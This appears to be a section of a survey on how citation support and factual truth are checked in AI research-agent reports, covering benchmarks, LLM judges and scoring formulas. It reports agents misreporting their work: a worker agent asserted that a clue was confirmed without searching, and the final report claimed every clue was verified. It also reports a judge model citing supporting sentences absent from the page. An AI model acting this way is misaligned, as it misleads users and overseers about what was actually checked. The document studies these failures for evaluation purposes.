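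The judge in this test was Jev, a model that estimates the probability that the evidence supports the calculation. With a cutoff of 0.8, it accepted four of six clearly wrong swaps and rejected two of six harmless ones, in which the new cell gave the same fact under another heading.

Repeating the column heading beside each citation made Jev reject all four wrong-column citations the researchers retested, but it also lowered the scores of some harmless swaps. On 36 new pages, the change stopped Jev from accepting the two wrong citations it had accepted before, but the number of good original citations it rejected in those same cases rose from five to six. These small, constructed samples show that the error happens, but not how common it is in real reports.

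### How much of the page the judge sees

Judges can also reject a good citation because they never see the relevant text. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. One used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find passages in the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had written from the papers.

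Cochran discovered that the initial scores, in which the wiki's citations did far better, came from a script that kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. The RAG passages were about 2,500 characters long and the wiki excerpts about 430, so the cut affected 128 of the 132 cited RAG claims and none of the wiki's 241.

| Cited claims judged supported | RAG | Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, shortened passages | 18.9% | 40.2% |
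| LLM judge, full passages | 53.8% | 41.5% |
| First human annotator, full passages | 78% | 78% |
| Second human annotator, full passages | 78% | 86% |

Giving the judge full passages instead of truncated ones reversed the ranking of the two systems, even though the citations were the same. Random variation explains little of this, because rerunning the judge on the truncated passages gave RAG only 22.7%. The annotators then labeled 50 claims from each system and found no clear difference between the two.

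Even with full passages, the judge agreed with one annotator on only 69 of the 100 claims and with the other on only 65, while the annotators agreed with each other on 94. In every remaining disagreement, the annotator accepted a claim that the judge called partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted, even though both had instructions to be strict about partial support.

In one case, the judge wrongly flagged a hazard ratio (a comparison of risk between two groups) of 1.38 as an error because it found 1.37 in the source. The source gave both numbers, for two definitions of the outcome, and the answer had reported both correctly.

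Cochran also had two judge models rate the groundedness of whole answers from 1 to 10. Their rankings were practically unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), which is another reason to prefer claim-by-claim checks. None of these figures shows whether the wiki's claims match the original papers, because the judge and the annotators compared the claims with the wiki's own pages, which are a model's summaries.

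### Invented reasons for accepting a citation

Models that judge citations usually explain their verdicts, but *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the explanation will expose a bad verdict. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The easy alterations replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. The hard ones kept the case but changed the page number, so the text was still about the same dispute. Each of 14 model set-ups then received the passage and the text of the cited page and decided whether the citation supported the point.

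The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the changed page numbers in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs. Some apparent misses may be correct, since a changed page can support the point by chance. Legal analysts who labeled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

For about two-thirds of the changed page numbers that GPT-5 accepted, it claimed in its explanation that the page expressly stated something that wasn't there. One citation, to a case about an Atlantic City casino, supported a quotation about analyzing statements "in context". Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, a page that describes competition among casinos. GPT-5 accepted the changed citation and quoted a supporting sentence that does not appear on page 371.

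Many of the altered citations came with a direct quotation. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted one of these, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have caught most of these errors. A text search can also protect against invented reasons if the judge has to copy out the passage it relies on, and software then confirms that the passage is on the page.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, instructing the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matched. On court opinions, GPT-5's detection of changed pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%. Claude Opus 4.6's detection improved more, from 36.5% to 51.5%, with a smaller increase in false alarms, from 4.1% to 5.1%. For most models, the prompt improved detection but also considerably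 increased false alarms.

### Estimating the true rate of bad citations

Because a judge misses some bad citations and flags some good ones, the share it flags usually differs from the share that is bad. Evaluators who know both error rates can correct for them. Let p be the true share of bad citations, d the detection rate (the share of bad citations that the judge flags) and a the false alarm rate (the share of good citations that it flags). The share flagged, f, is then

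f = p × d + (1 − p) × a

and solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (d − a)

Suppose a judge flags 15% of the citations in a set of reports. Verma's rates for changed page numbers in legal briefs are 54.0% detection and 5.4% false alarms for Claude Opus 4.6, and 77.0% and 14.4% for GPT-5. These give

- Claude Opus 4.6: (15 − 5.4) / (54.0 − 5.4) = 9.6 / 48.6, or about 20% bad citations
- GPT-5: (15 − 14.4) / (77.0 − 14.4) = 0.6 / 62.6, or about 1%

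When 15% of citations are flagged, about one citation in five is bad if Claude did the flagging, and about one in a hundred if GPT-5 did. About 71% of Claude's flags would be right, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's, so individual flags from the two judges deserve very different treatment. They would not both flag 15% of the citations in the same reports. If 20% of the citations were bad, GPT-5 would flag about 27%.

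The answer depends heavily on which error rates go into the formula. Here is the same 15% with other rates from Verma's study:

| Source of the error rates | Estimate with Claude Opus 4.6 | Estimate with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed page numbers, briefs | 20% | 1% |
| Changed page numbers, court opinions | 34% | 8% |
| Unrelated cases, briefs | 10% | 1% |

Claude's estimate changes from 20% to 34% between briefs and court opinions, even though they are closely related kinds of writing. The estimate halves if the bad citations are blatant instead of subtle.

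The formula works on new material only if the judge makes both kinds of error at the same rates as on the test set, though the share of bad citations can differ. That is a fair assumption for next month's reports from the same agent on similar questions, with the same judge, prompt and length of source text. It is a poor assumption when applying rates from planted legal errors to a market report, where a typical bad citation might be a relevant page that lacks one figure. An impossible result means that the rates don't fit the material or the sample is too small. For example, if GPT-5 flagged 12% of citations, the brief rates would put the share of bad ones at −4%.

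Sample size matters more than usual here because dividing by d − a magnifies random error. If a judge flags 15% of 200 citations, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. For Claude's estimate of 20%, the margin grows to about 10 points, and uncertainty in the error rates would widen it further.

The best place to measure a judge's errors is in the reports under evaluation. Oumi did something like this for Google's AI Overviews, using hand-verified accuracy rates for its judges in its estimates. Evaluators can also do without d and a altogether, by checking a random sample of the flagged citations and another of the citations that passed. If 60% of the flagged sample and 8% of the passed sample turn out to be bad, and the judge flagged 15% overall, the estimate is

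0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.08 = 15.8%

Checking only the flagged citations would find just 9 of those 15.8 percentage points and would miss every bad citation that the judge passed.

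## Checking whether the claim is true

A support check only tests whether the cited page backs the claim. To find out whether the Vellan Dam opened in 1962, a checker needs other evidence, usually from an answer key, a rubric written by experts, a new search or a specialist's judgment. These sources differ widely in cost and in how much of a report they cover.

### Answer keys and expert rubrics

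A short question can have an answer key. Once someone has looked up the year the dam opened, software can grade any number of agents against it with almost no extra work. Benchmarks such as BrowseComp work this way. But a long report on the dam might make a hundred claims about its cost, its engineers and its floods, and nobody can write a key for those in advance without knowing which claims an agent will make.

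An expert rubric lists what a good report on a particular question should contain, and a grader marks off each item. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with rubrics for 101 questions, took over 2,800 hours of expert work. That is about 28 hours per question. A rubric can reveal that a report has left out an important fact, which checking the report's own claims can't do. But a grader can use it to check only the points on its list, and the list goes out of date.

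### Searching for other evidence

A fresh search can test any claim for which public evidence exists, whether or not the report cites a source. When the cited link for the price of Ansys was dead, Haque and colleagues confirmed the price from other sources. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes an agent that picks out statements about things like numbers, dates and events, searches the web for each one, and labels it right, wrong or unknown. On 80 statements, the agent agreed with human experts 73% of the time, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as the same label. An expert working with GPT-5.2 then re-examined 20 disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them.

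A search that includes the claimed answer, such as "Vellan Dam opened 1962", will tend to find pages that agree with it, while a neutral search, such as "Vellan Dam opening date", could find pages that give any year. Ben Avraham and colleagues therefore have a model write neutral queries. The model then reads the results twice, first looking for passages that confirm the claim and then for passages that contradict it. To limit the work, their system checks only the 30 most important claims in each report.

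A search may also find a good source for a claim whose own citation is bad. *CompareDR* (2026) requires the judge to give two verdicts on each claim. The judge bases the first only on the original citation, so finding a better source doesn't change it. The second is on whether the claim is true, and for this the judge may use all the evidence, including the original source. A judge could therefore still call a claim true mainly because the cited page agrees with it. A stricter truth check would exclude that page and any pages that copied from it.

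### How often specialists are right

Asking a specialist is the most expensive option, and most benchmarks treat the specialist's verdict as the truth. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialists' verdicts are reliable enough to be used this way.

They reject citation checking as a measure of truth for two reasons. It skips claims without citations, which in research reports are often the ones that combine several papers. It also treats support from one text as support from the scientific literature, although that text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

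The researchers recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they would judge. The students wrote research questions, deep research agents answered them, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers then selected about 40 sentences per report, favoring those that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

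The researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers among these. They made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. One sentence put the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes in soil at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the researchers changed it to one per 300. Another listed perseverance "among the factors" behind language learners' listening scores, and the altered version called it the primary factor. The other 23 claims were true. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew they had to pass them to be paid in full.

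Without AI verdicts, the students judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly, or 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims were false, a student who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The students accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, since at most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been rejections of true claims.

This doesn't mean that specialists misjudge 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, where most claims are true, because the planted errors were subtle and made up a larger share of the test. The researchers also confirmed the true test claims largely by comparing them with their citations, the method they otherwise reject, though they kept to narrow claims such as a single statistic. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that one specialist's judgments of a long report are correct.

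### Challengers and auditors

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to let anyone with better evidence overturn a verdict. In their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, the benchmark stores a verdict and a written justification for every claim. Each round then has four steps:

1. A challenger, which is an AI verifier, judges all the claims.
2. Where it disagrees with the stored verdict, it must submit its own verdict with evidence.
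3. An auditor compares the two justifications and changes the verdict only if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The accepted changes become the next version of the benchmark, and the challenger receives a score against that version.

The same students first worked alone, then audited three challengers of increasing strength without knowing how good the challengers were. Their accuracy on the hidden claims was 60.8% when they worked alone and rose to 80.4%, about 86% and 90.9% with the successive challengers.

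The researchers also report how students and the first challenger combined. Converted from percentages into numbers of claims, the results are:

| Student alone | Challenger | Test claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 64 | 64 |
| right | wrong | 23 | 19 |
| wrong | right | 40 | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | 0 |

Working alone, the students got 87 claims right and the challenger got 104, but together they got 115. The students were fairly good at recognizing the better argument, whether it was their own or the challenger's. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both sides had wrong, so a second look seems to have helped only when someone brought new evidence. Further gains therefore depended on finding a stronger challenger.

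Experts spent over 400 hours building the whole benchmark of 944 claims from 20 reports, or roughly 25 minutes per claim. The first round took about two-thirds of the effort on the main test set, because later rounds involved only disputed claims. Even with this effort, the benchmark covered only a sample of the claims in each report. A full report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult one can take hours to check.

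### A verifier that reads whole documents

The strongest challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier. It reads the whole report for context, searches broadly, summarizes the documents it finds, and asks detailed follow-up questions about each one. If the evidence is still insufficient, it can search once more.

Huang and colleagues compared it with several existing tools. One was SAFE, which splits a sentence into separate facts and judges them from the short extracts that a search engine returns. Another was GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that they adapted to check claims. All versions below use GPT-4.1, and the verifiers only had to decide whether the literature supported a claim.

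| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% | negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | 76.4% | $0.21 |

DeepFact-Eval was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than GPT Researcher. About 60% of the test claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have been slightly more accurate than using SAFE. SAFE often rejected a claim because it found no evidence. GPT Researcher accepted nearly every claim, including roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. It tended to treat a document on the right topic as enough evidence, much like the judges that pass weak citations in support checks.

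The size of DeepFact-Eval's lead is uncertain because it was the challenger in two of the three audit rounds, so some of the verdicts it was scored against came from its own arguments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to a challenger's tendencies, and they plan new expert audits to correct for this.

DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels in ExpertQA, an older set of answers that experts had already graded. When experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, they agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. This is some independent evidence that the verifier is accurate, and it suggests that the original labels are risky to use as an answer key.

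At these prices, checking a report with 100 claims would cost $116 one claim at a time, or $21 in groups of ten. The prices date from December 2025, and comparable models have since become much cheaper. The verifier is also limited to published sources, so it can't settle a claim that needs a new experiment.

### Well-cited falsehoods and outdated reports

Ben Avraham and colleagues make a broader argument for giving evaluators search tools. They think an evaluator should have abilities similar to those of the agent it grades, a principle they call "capability parity". An evaluator given only the cited pages can't detect when all of them are wrong, and one that relies on what it learned in training has no information about later events. Either could give a high score to a fluent, well-cited report that is false or out of date.

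To test the first problem, the researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false one, both cited to sources that support them. In one pair, the true claim was that people use virtually all of their brains, citing Britannica, and the false one was that they use only 10%, citing the website Gaia. The researchers assembled sets of 15 claims and gradually replaced true ones with false ones. FACT, which compares claims with their cited pages, gave every set a score of about 100%. DREAM's factuality score, which comes from an independent search, fell almost in proportion to the share of false claims.

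FACT could hardly have produced a different result, since the researchers had chosen sources that matched the claims. The experiment is therefore more a demonstration than a discovery. It also doesn't show that search was necessary, because the researchers didn't test a model without search on the same claims. Many of the false claims were famous myths, including a flat Earth and a faked Moon landing, which a language model would probably recognize from memory. A few of the "false" versions are also hard to call false, such as the claim that widespread use of electric cars "may increase emissions".

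Their second experiment, on outdated information, is more convincing. They chose 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as TikTok's legal status in the US, and had an agent write three reports on each. The agent could use information available as of December 2025 for one report. For the other two, they blocked search results published after the start of January 2025 and January 2024, respectively. They compared DREAM's scores with two scores from RACE, which grades reports against criteria that a model writes without searching.

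| Latest information in the report | DREAM checklist | RACE comprehensiveness | RACE insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 79.35 | 50.02 | 50.54 |
| January 2025 | 44.80 | 50.04 | 48.78 |
| January 2024 | 22.34 | 44.81 | 41.68 |

RACE barely penalized reports for being almost a year out of date. For TikTok, its criteria included whether the report gave the deadline for selling the US business, which an outdated deadline could satisfy. DREAM's agent searched the web first, and its checklist included whether the report gave the current deadline of January 23, 2026.

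The checklist score is the share of expected facts that a report mentions, so it measures coverage rather than the truth of each sentence. An outdated report loses points for leaving out recent events, but it would lose the same points if it said nothing about the deadline. A checker therefore still has to test individual claims to find the wrong ones.

### Claims nobody can settle

Even a good search leaves some claims unresolved. The evidence may be behind a paywall or in an archive, sources may conflict, or the claim may be too vague to check. Evaluators then need a default rule for handling these claims, and their rules differ considerably.

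*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI answers about politics and current events, uses a lenient rule. Raters mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and mark everything else "true", including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement.

Ben Avraham and colleagues leave unverifiable claims out of the calculation. With partial support worth half a point, their factuality score is

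F = (N_supported + 0.5 × N_partial) / (N_supported + N_partial + N_contradicted)

Huang and colleagues label a sentence "inconclusive" if it has at least one part that reliable sources neither confirm nor refute. One example is the statement that reinforcement learning is "the most promising approach" to scheduling under changing conditions, which recent reviews don't establish. But when they score verifiers, they merge "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into one category of unsupported claims. *DeepResearchEval* likewise gives credit only for statements its agent finds correct. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) goes further, with a prompt that requires the checker to label a document's central claim as misinformation if the checker finds no corroboration in its memory or through a search.

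Suppose two reports on the Vellan Dam, A and B, contain 100 claims each. A checker confirms 80 claims in report A, finds 5 contradicted and can't settle 15. In report B, the checker confirms 88, finds 8 contradicted and can't settle 4.

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Error rate, report A | Error rate, report B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as true | 5/100 = 5% | 8/100 = 8% |
| Leave them out | 5/85 = 5.9% | 8/96 = 8.3% |
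| Count them as errors | 20/100 = 20% | 12/100 = 12% |

Report A looks better under the first two rules and worse under the third, although the checker's findings are the same in every row.

How errors are counted can change published results just as much. In *DeepResearchEval*, three research agents were almost tied, with 76.6% of Gemini's statements, 76.4% of DeepSeek's and 76.2% of OpenAI's judged right. If only contradicted statements count as errors, the agents differ more, with error rates of 4.8% for Gemini, 5.9% for OpenAI and 7.2% for DeepSeek.

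Saeed and Razniewski (2026) give a more extreme example in *LLMpedia*. They had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. The error rate is therefore about 1% if unverifiable claims are counted as true, and about 32% if they are counted as false.

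Each rule also rewards different behavior. If unsettled claims count as true, an agent can improve its score by adding statements too obscure or vague to contradict. Leaving unsettled claims out of the score removes that reward but doesn't penalize such statements. Counting them as errors discourages padding, but it also penalizes correct facts from little-known archives. It also makes the score depend on the checker's skill, because a weak search leaves more claims unsettled. This is partly why SAFE's accuracy is low.

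Publishing all three counts avoids most of these problems. If the checker's other verdicts are right, report A's true error rate is between 5% and 20%. A specialist could then concentrate on the 15 unsettled claims. If 3 of them were false and 12 true, the error rate would be 8%.

Applying a default rule still requires judgment, because people also disagree about what counts as a clear contradiction. Wilde and colleagues' experts scored only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. For example, they could differ over whether there was enough evidence that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure.

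The AI judge in *NewsBench* was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, and found that 60% were either false or had a real ambiguity or evidence problem. One was the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

With this judge, Wilde and colleagues report average false-claim rates of 0.85% for GPT-5.5, 3.07% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.62% for Grok 4.3 and 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates are not directly comparable with the 18% to 41% of statements that *DeepResearchEval* did not find to be correct, because the two studies differed in their questions, systems, answer lengths and treatment of claims that nobody could settle.

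### Claims that were true when written

A claim that was true when a report was written can later become false. In early January 2025, a report could correctly give January 19 as the deadline for selling TikTok's US business. By December 2025, several extensions had moved the deadline to January 23, 2026. A checker working in December would find plenty of evidence against the report, even though the agent had made no mistake.

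Wilde and colleagues deal with this by telling raters the date of each answer and having them judge its claims by the information available then. This is the fair way to grade an agent, and it still counts errors caused by stale sources. A report written in December 2025 that gave the January 2025 deadline as current would be wrong on the day it appeared. Someone about to rely on an old report needs to know whether the claim is still true. A checker can record both verdicts, for example "true on January 5, no longer true on December 20".

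To judge an old report fairly, a checker can exclude search results published after the report's date, as Ben Avraham and colleagues did when they created their outdated reports. This isn't foolproof, because website owners often update a page without changing its address. An archived copy from around the report's date is better evidence of what the page contained at the time.

New evidence can change the verdict on a claim even when the underlying facts haven't changed. SciFact, a set of scientific claims with expert labels, contains the claim that medications for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The claim is labeled "true", based on a study that found no increase. When DeepFact-Eval labeled it false, Huang and colleagues traced the disagreement to newer research, including a 2024 study,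 that followed patients for longer and found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies cover a broader range of conditions, so they don't directly refute the original claim, but a report written today should mention them, which a report from 2012 could not have done.

Medical guidelines also change over time, but each edition has a date, which makes the changes easier to track. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 cases where an automatic verifier had rejected a claim about heart treatment. It counted only real errors as hallucinations, separating them from mistakes by the verifier, claims based on sources outside the verifier's collection, and claims based on a different version of the guidelines. Recording which edition a checker used makes it possible to tell an invented dose from one that was standard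 advice a few years earlier.

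## Combining the two checks in one score or table

After a support check and a truth check, every claim has two verdicts, and evaluators have to decide how to combine them. Existing benchmarks take four main approaches. BrowseComp counts right answers and ignores citations. DeepResearch Bench scores citations and the quality of the report, with no truth check. *DRACO* (2026) gives separate scores for accuracy and citations, and *Mind2Web 2* (2025) gives one score that requires both. The approach determines what happens to the two mixed cases:

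| Benchmark | True claim with a bad citation | False claim that its source supports |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | full credit | no credit |
| DeepResearch Bench | lowers the citation score | raises the citation score |
| *DRACO* | can raise accuracy and lower citation quality | can lower accuracy and raise citation quality |
| *Mind2Web 2* | no credit | usually full credit |

*Mind2Web 2* is designed to test both correctness and citation support, but it checks most facts against the cited pages, so it usually accepts false claims that those pages support.

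### Scoring only the answer

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that take a lot of searching to find. It grades answers only against an answer key, so an agent gets full marks for a guess that happens to be right.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a case of this kind. The task was to identify a 2008 essay by a PhD candidate in history. One clue was that the writer gave seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A worker agent reported that Alexis Peri matched this clue, but the log contains no searches by that worker, and several of the talks were not clearly about the siege. The main agent repeated the claim, and the final report presented every clue as confirmed. The essay title was correct, so checking it against an answer key would reveal no error.

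Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, report citation scores beside accuracy for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. They replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and annotators marked the ones that contain evidence for each question, 6.1 on average. Citation precision here is the share of an agent's cited documents that are on the marked list. Recall is the share of the marked list that the agent cites. These are some of the results with the stronger search tool:

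| Model | Answer accuracy | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.1% | 83.4% | 62.3% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 91.8% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.1% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.7% | 64.9% | 41.5% |

The scores date from August 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five. The scores still show that agents can rank differently on accuracy and citation quality. o3 cited more precisely than GPT-5 but got fewer answers right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest accuracy of the five but the third-best citation precision.

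This kind of precision is also looser than a support check. It counts a citation as good if the document is marked and bad if it isn't, regardless of whether the document supports the sentence it's attached to. Chen and colleagues report only averages for each agent, so a reader can't tell whether the right answers were the ones with good citations.

### Scoring citations and quality without a truth check

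DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Its two parts are FACT, the support check mentioned earlier, and RACE. RACE compares the report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, then calculates

RACE = 100 × S_report / (S_report + S_reference)

where each S is the judge's score. A report as good as the reference gets 50. The reference reports are Gemini Deep Research's from April 2025.

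On September 14, 2026, the top entry on the official RACE leaderboard scored 55.99. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, reports scores of 55.25 for the company's own agent, 54.95 for ChatGPT's, 53.43 for Claude's and 50.21 for Gemini's. On a single task, 55.25 would mean that the judge scored the agent's report about 23% higher than the reference report.

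None of RACE's four dimensions measures factual accuracy. A judge may notice an obvious mistake, but nobody looks up the facts. FACT doesn't check accuracy either, only whether the cited sources support the claims. Meituan's agent has a RACE score near the top of the ranking, but Meituan published no FACT results, so there is no published check of the agent's citations.

Support rates can also leave out invented links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that existing benchmarks for research agents don't verify that cited URLs exist. Suppose 10% of an agent's links are invented and the evaluator skips pages that fail to load. If 78% of the remaining links support their claims, only about 70% of all the agent's links do.

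### Separate scores for accuracy and citations

For each of its 100 tasks, *DRACO* has a list of criteria that experts drafted with help from a language model. The average list has 39.3 criteria. About 20 are facts that the report must state correctly and about 5 concern citations, while the rest cover depth and presentation. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Each has a weight, which is negative for faults such as dangerous medical advice, and the score is

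score = total weight of the criteria met / total of all positive weights

with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Applying this to each group of criteria gives separate scores:

| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 45.8% |
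| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 39.7% | 42.5% |

These results are from February 2026. Perplexity built the benchmark and its own agent came first, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but the company sent a task back for revision whenever its agent scored above 90%, which works against that agent. The scores also depend on the judge. Perplexity's agent scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although the top four systems came in the same order with all three judges tested.

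In this table, systems with better accuracy also have better citations. The true claims may still not be the well-cited ones, because a better agent could improve at both without improving on the same claims. The published scores can't show whether they are, because the accuracy and citation criteria don't refer to the same set of claims. The accuracy criteria cover facts that the experts expected to see, and the citation criteria are mostly about whether the report cites primary sources. Neither covers facts that the experts didn't think of.

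*DRACO* also combines all its criteria into one total, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Citation criteria make up about 12% of the average list of criteria. A report that failed all of them and passed the rest would still pass about 88% of its criteria.

### One score that needs both

*Mind2Web 2* doesn't allow this kind of compensation. Its 130 tasks include finding several pieces of furniture that meet a set of requirements and providing links to them. Each task has a tree of criteria, with 50 nodes on average and up to 603. The smallest criteria are yes-or-no questions scored 1 or 0, such as whether the linked page shows the price given in the answer. Larger criteria get their scores from the smaller ones beneath them.

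A criterion can be critical, meaning that failing it fails the criterion above, or non-critical, meaning that it earns partial credit. The score s(v) of a larger criterion v is

- 0 if any critical criterion directly beneath it scores less than 1
- the average of the non-critical scores beneath it, if every critical one scores 1
- 1 if every criterion beneath it is critical and scores 1

Some criteria also depend on earlier ones. If a task asks for a paper and then its first author's email address, an answer with the wrong paper gets no credit for the email address.

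Suppose a task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget. The budget check is critical and the five items are non-critical, but each item has its own critical checks, including whether its link supports the details. If an agent finds four suitable items but gives a bad link for one of them, three items score 1 and two score 0, so the task scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the total price is over budget, the task scores 0.

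The benchmark reports the average task score and the share of tasks with a perfect score. In mid-2025, OpenAI Deep Research did best, with an average of 0.54 and perfect scores on 28% of tasks. People who tried 30 of the tasks averaged 0.79, with perfect scores on 54%. Those results are too old to be much evidence of how current agents perform.

A score of 0 for an item doesn't show whether the item was wrong or only its link. To find out what had gone wrong, annotators read the answers to the same 30 tasks and labeled seven kinds of error:

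| Error | What happened | Check it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Information not found | The agent says it couldn't find something | neither, since there is no claim |
| Partly missing | The answer has too few items or steps | neither |
| Criteria violation | The answer breaks a requirement or contains an obvious falsehood | truth |
| Invalid attribution | The link is dead or invented | support |
| Missing attribution | The claim has no source | support |
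| Synthesis error | The page is right but the answer misreports it | support, and often truth |
| Retrieval error | The page is irrelevant | support |

One human participant committed a criteria violation by listing the University of Waterloo, a Canadian university, as a US institution. OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, made an invalid attribution when it found the correct page for a fellowship but gave a link that differed from the real one by a few words.

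#### How reliable the judge is

The researchers tested the judge on 15 tasks, with two answers each. A human evaluator regraded 720 yes-or-no verdicts and disagreed with 35 of them. A developer of the judging software reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the evaluator had been wrong in 27. Of the other eight, three were the judge's mistakes, four involved text hidden in collapsed sections of a page, and one involved conflicting sources. The researchers leave out the case with conflicting sources, count 7 errors in 720, and report 99.03% accuracy for the judge.

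That figure may be slightly too high. The judge and the evaluator initially agreed on 95.1% of verdicts, and the person who settled the disputes had experience building these judges. The review also covered only disagreements, so it couldn't catch cases where both were wrong.

#### The assumption that cited pages are truthful

The researchers state that their method assumes pages are truthful and credible. A few criteria use fixed answers or outside services such as Google Maps, but for most facts the cited page is the only evidence, so an item counts as "correct" if it meets the task's requirements according to that page.

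This works well for the price of a wardrobe, because the shop's page is the authority on it, but less well for the opening year of the Vellan Dam, where the judge would accept a local historian's mistake.

The source conflict in the validation test shows the assumption's effect. An agent answered 2016 and cited two pages, one giving 2016 and the other 2017. The judge accepted the answer because one supporting page was enough. The human evaluator relied on the other page and rejected the answer. A separate truth check would have involved trying to find out which page was right.

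### Why two totals are not enough

Suppose a checker examines 100 claims and finds that 80 are true and 75 have support. These totals don't reveal how many claims are both. Call that number b. The rest of the joint table, a two-by-two count of the claims, follows from it:

| | Supported | Unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | b | 80 − b | 80 |
| False | 75 − b | b − 55 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

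None of these counts can be negative, so b must be between 55 and 75. The number of true but unsupported claims is therefore between 5 and 25, and the number of false but supported ones is between 0 and 20. More generally, if a share t of claims is true and a share s is supported, the share that is both lies between

max(0, t + s − 1) and min(t, s)

How much a good citation reveals about truth depends on where b falls in this range:

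| True and supported (b) | Share of supported claims that are true | Share of unsupported claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 73% | 100% |
| 60 | 80% | 80% |
| 75 | 100% | 20% |

If b is 60, knowing whether a claim is supported doesn't help predict whether it is true, because 80% of claims are true either way. If b is 75, support is an excellent predictor of truth. If b is 55, a supported claim is less likely to be true than an unsupported one. This could happen if an agent accurately cited unreliable websites for surprising claims and left common knowledge uncited.

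If b is 75, an editor who deletes all 25 unsupported claims would remove 20 false claims and 5 true ones. If b is 60, the same edit would remove 5 false claims and 20 true ones. The average of the two totals is 77.5% whatever the value of b, so the editor can't use it to tell how many true claims the edit would remove.

A benchmark could solve this by also publishing b, which is enough to fill in the whole table when combined with the two totals. A combined score alone isn't enough. If 60 of 100 claims are both true and supported, the other 40 could all be true claims with bad links, or all be false.

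### Studies that measure both

Few studies publish a joint table of the two checks. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the counts needed to build one for a system that answers questions about research papers and cites the pages it used. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the answers, then audited each one against the text of its cited pages, with instructions to reject anything that was true but not stated there.

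| Type of answer | Correct when supported | Correct when unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Free-form | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

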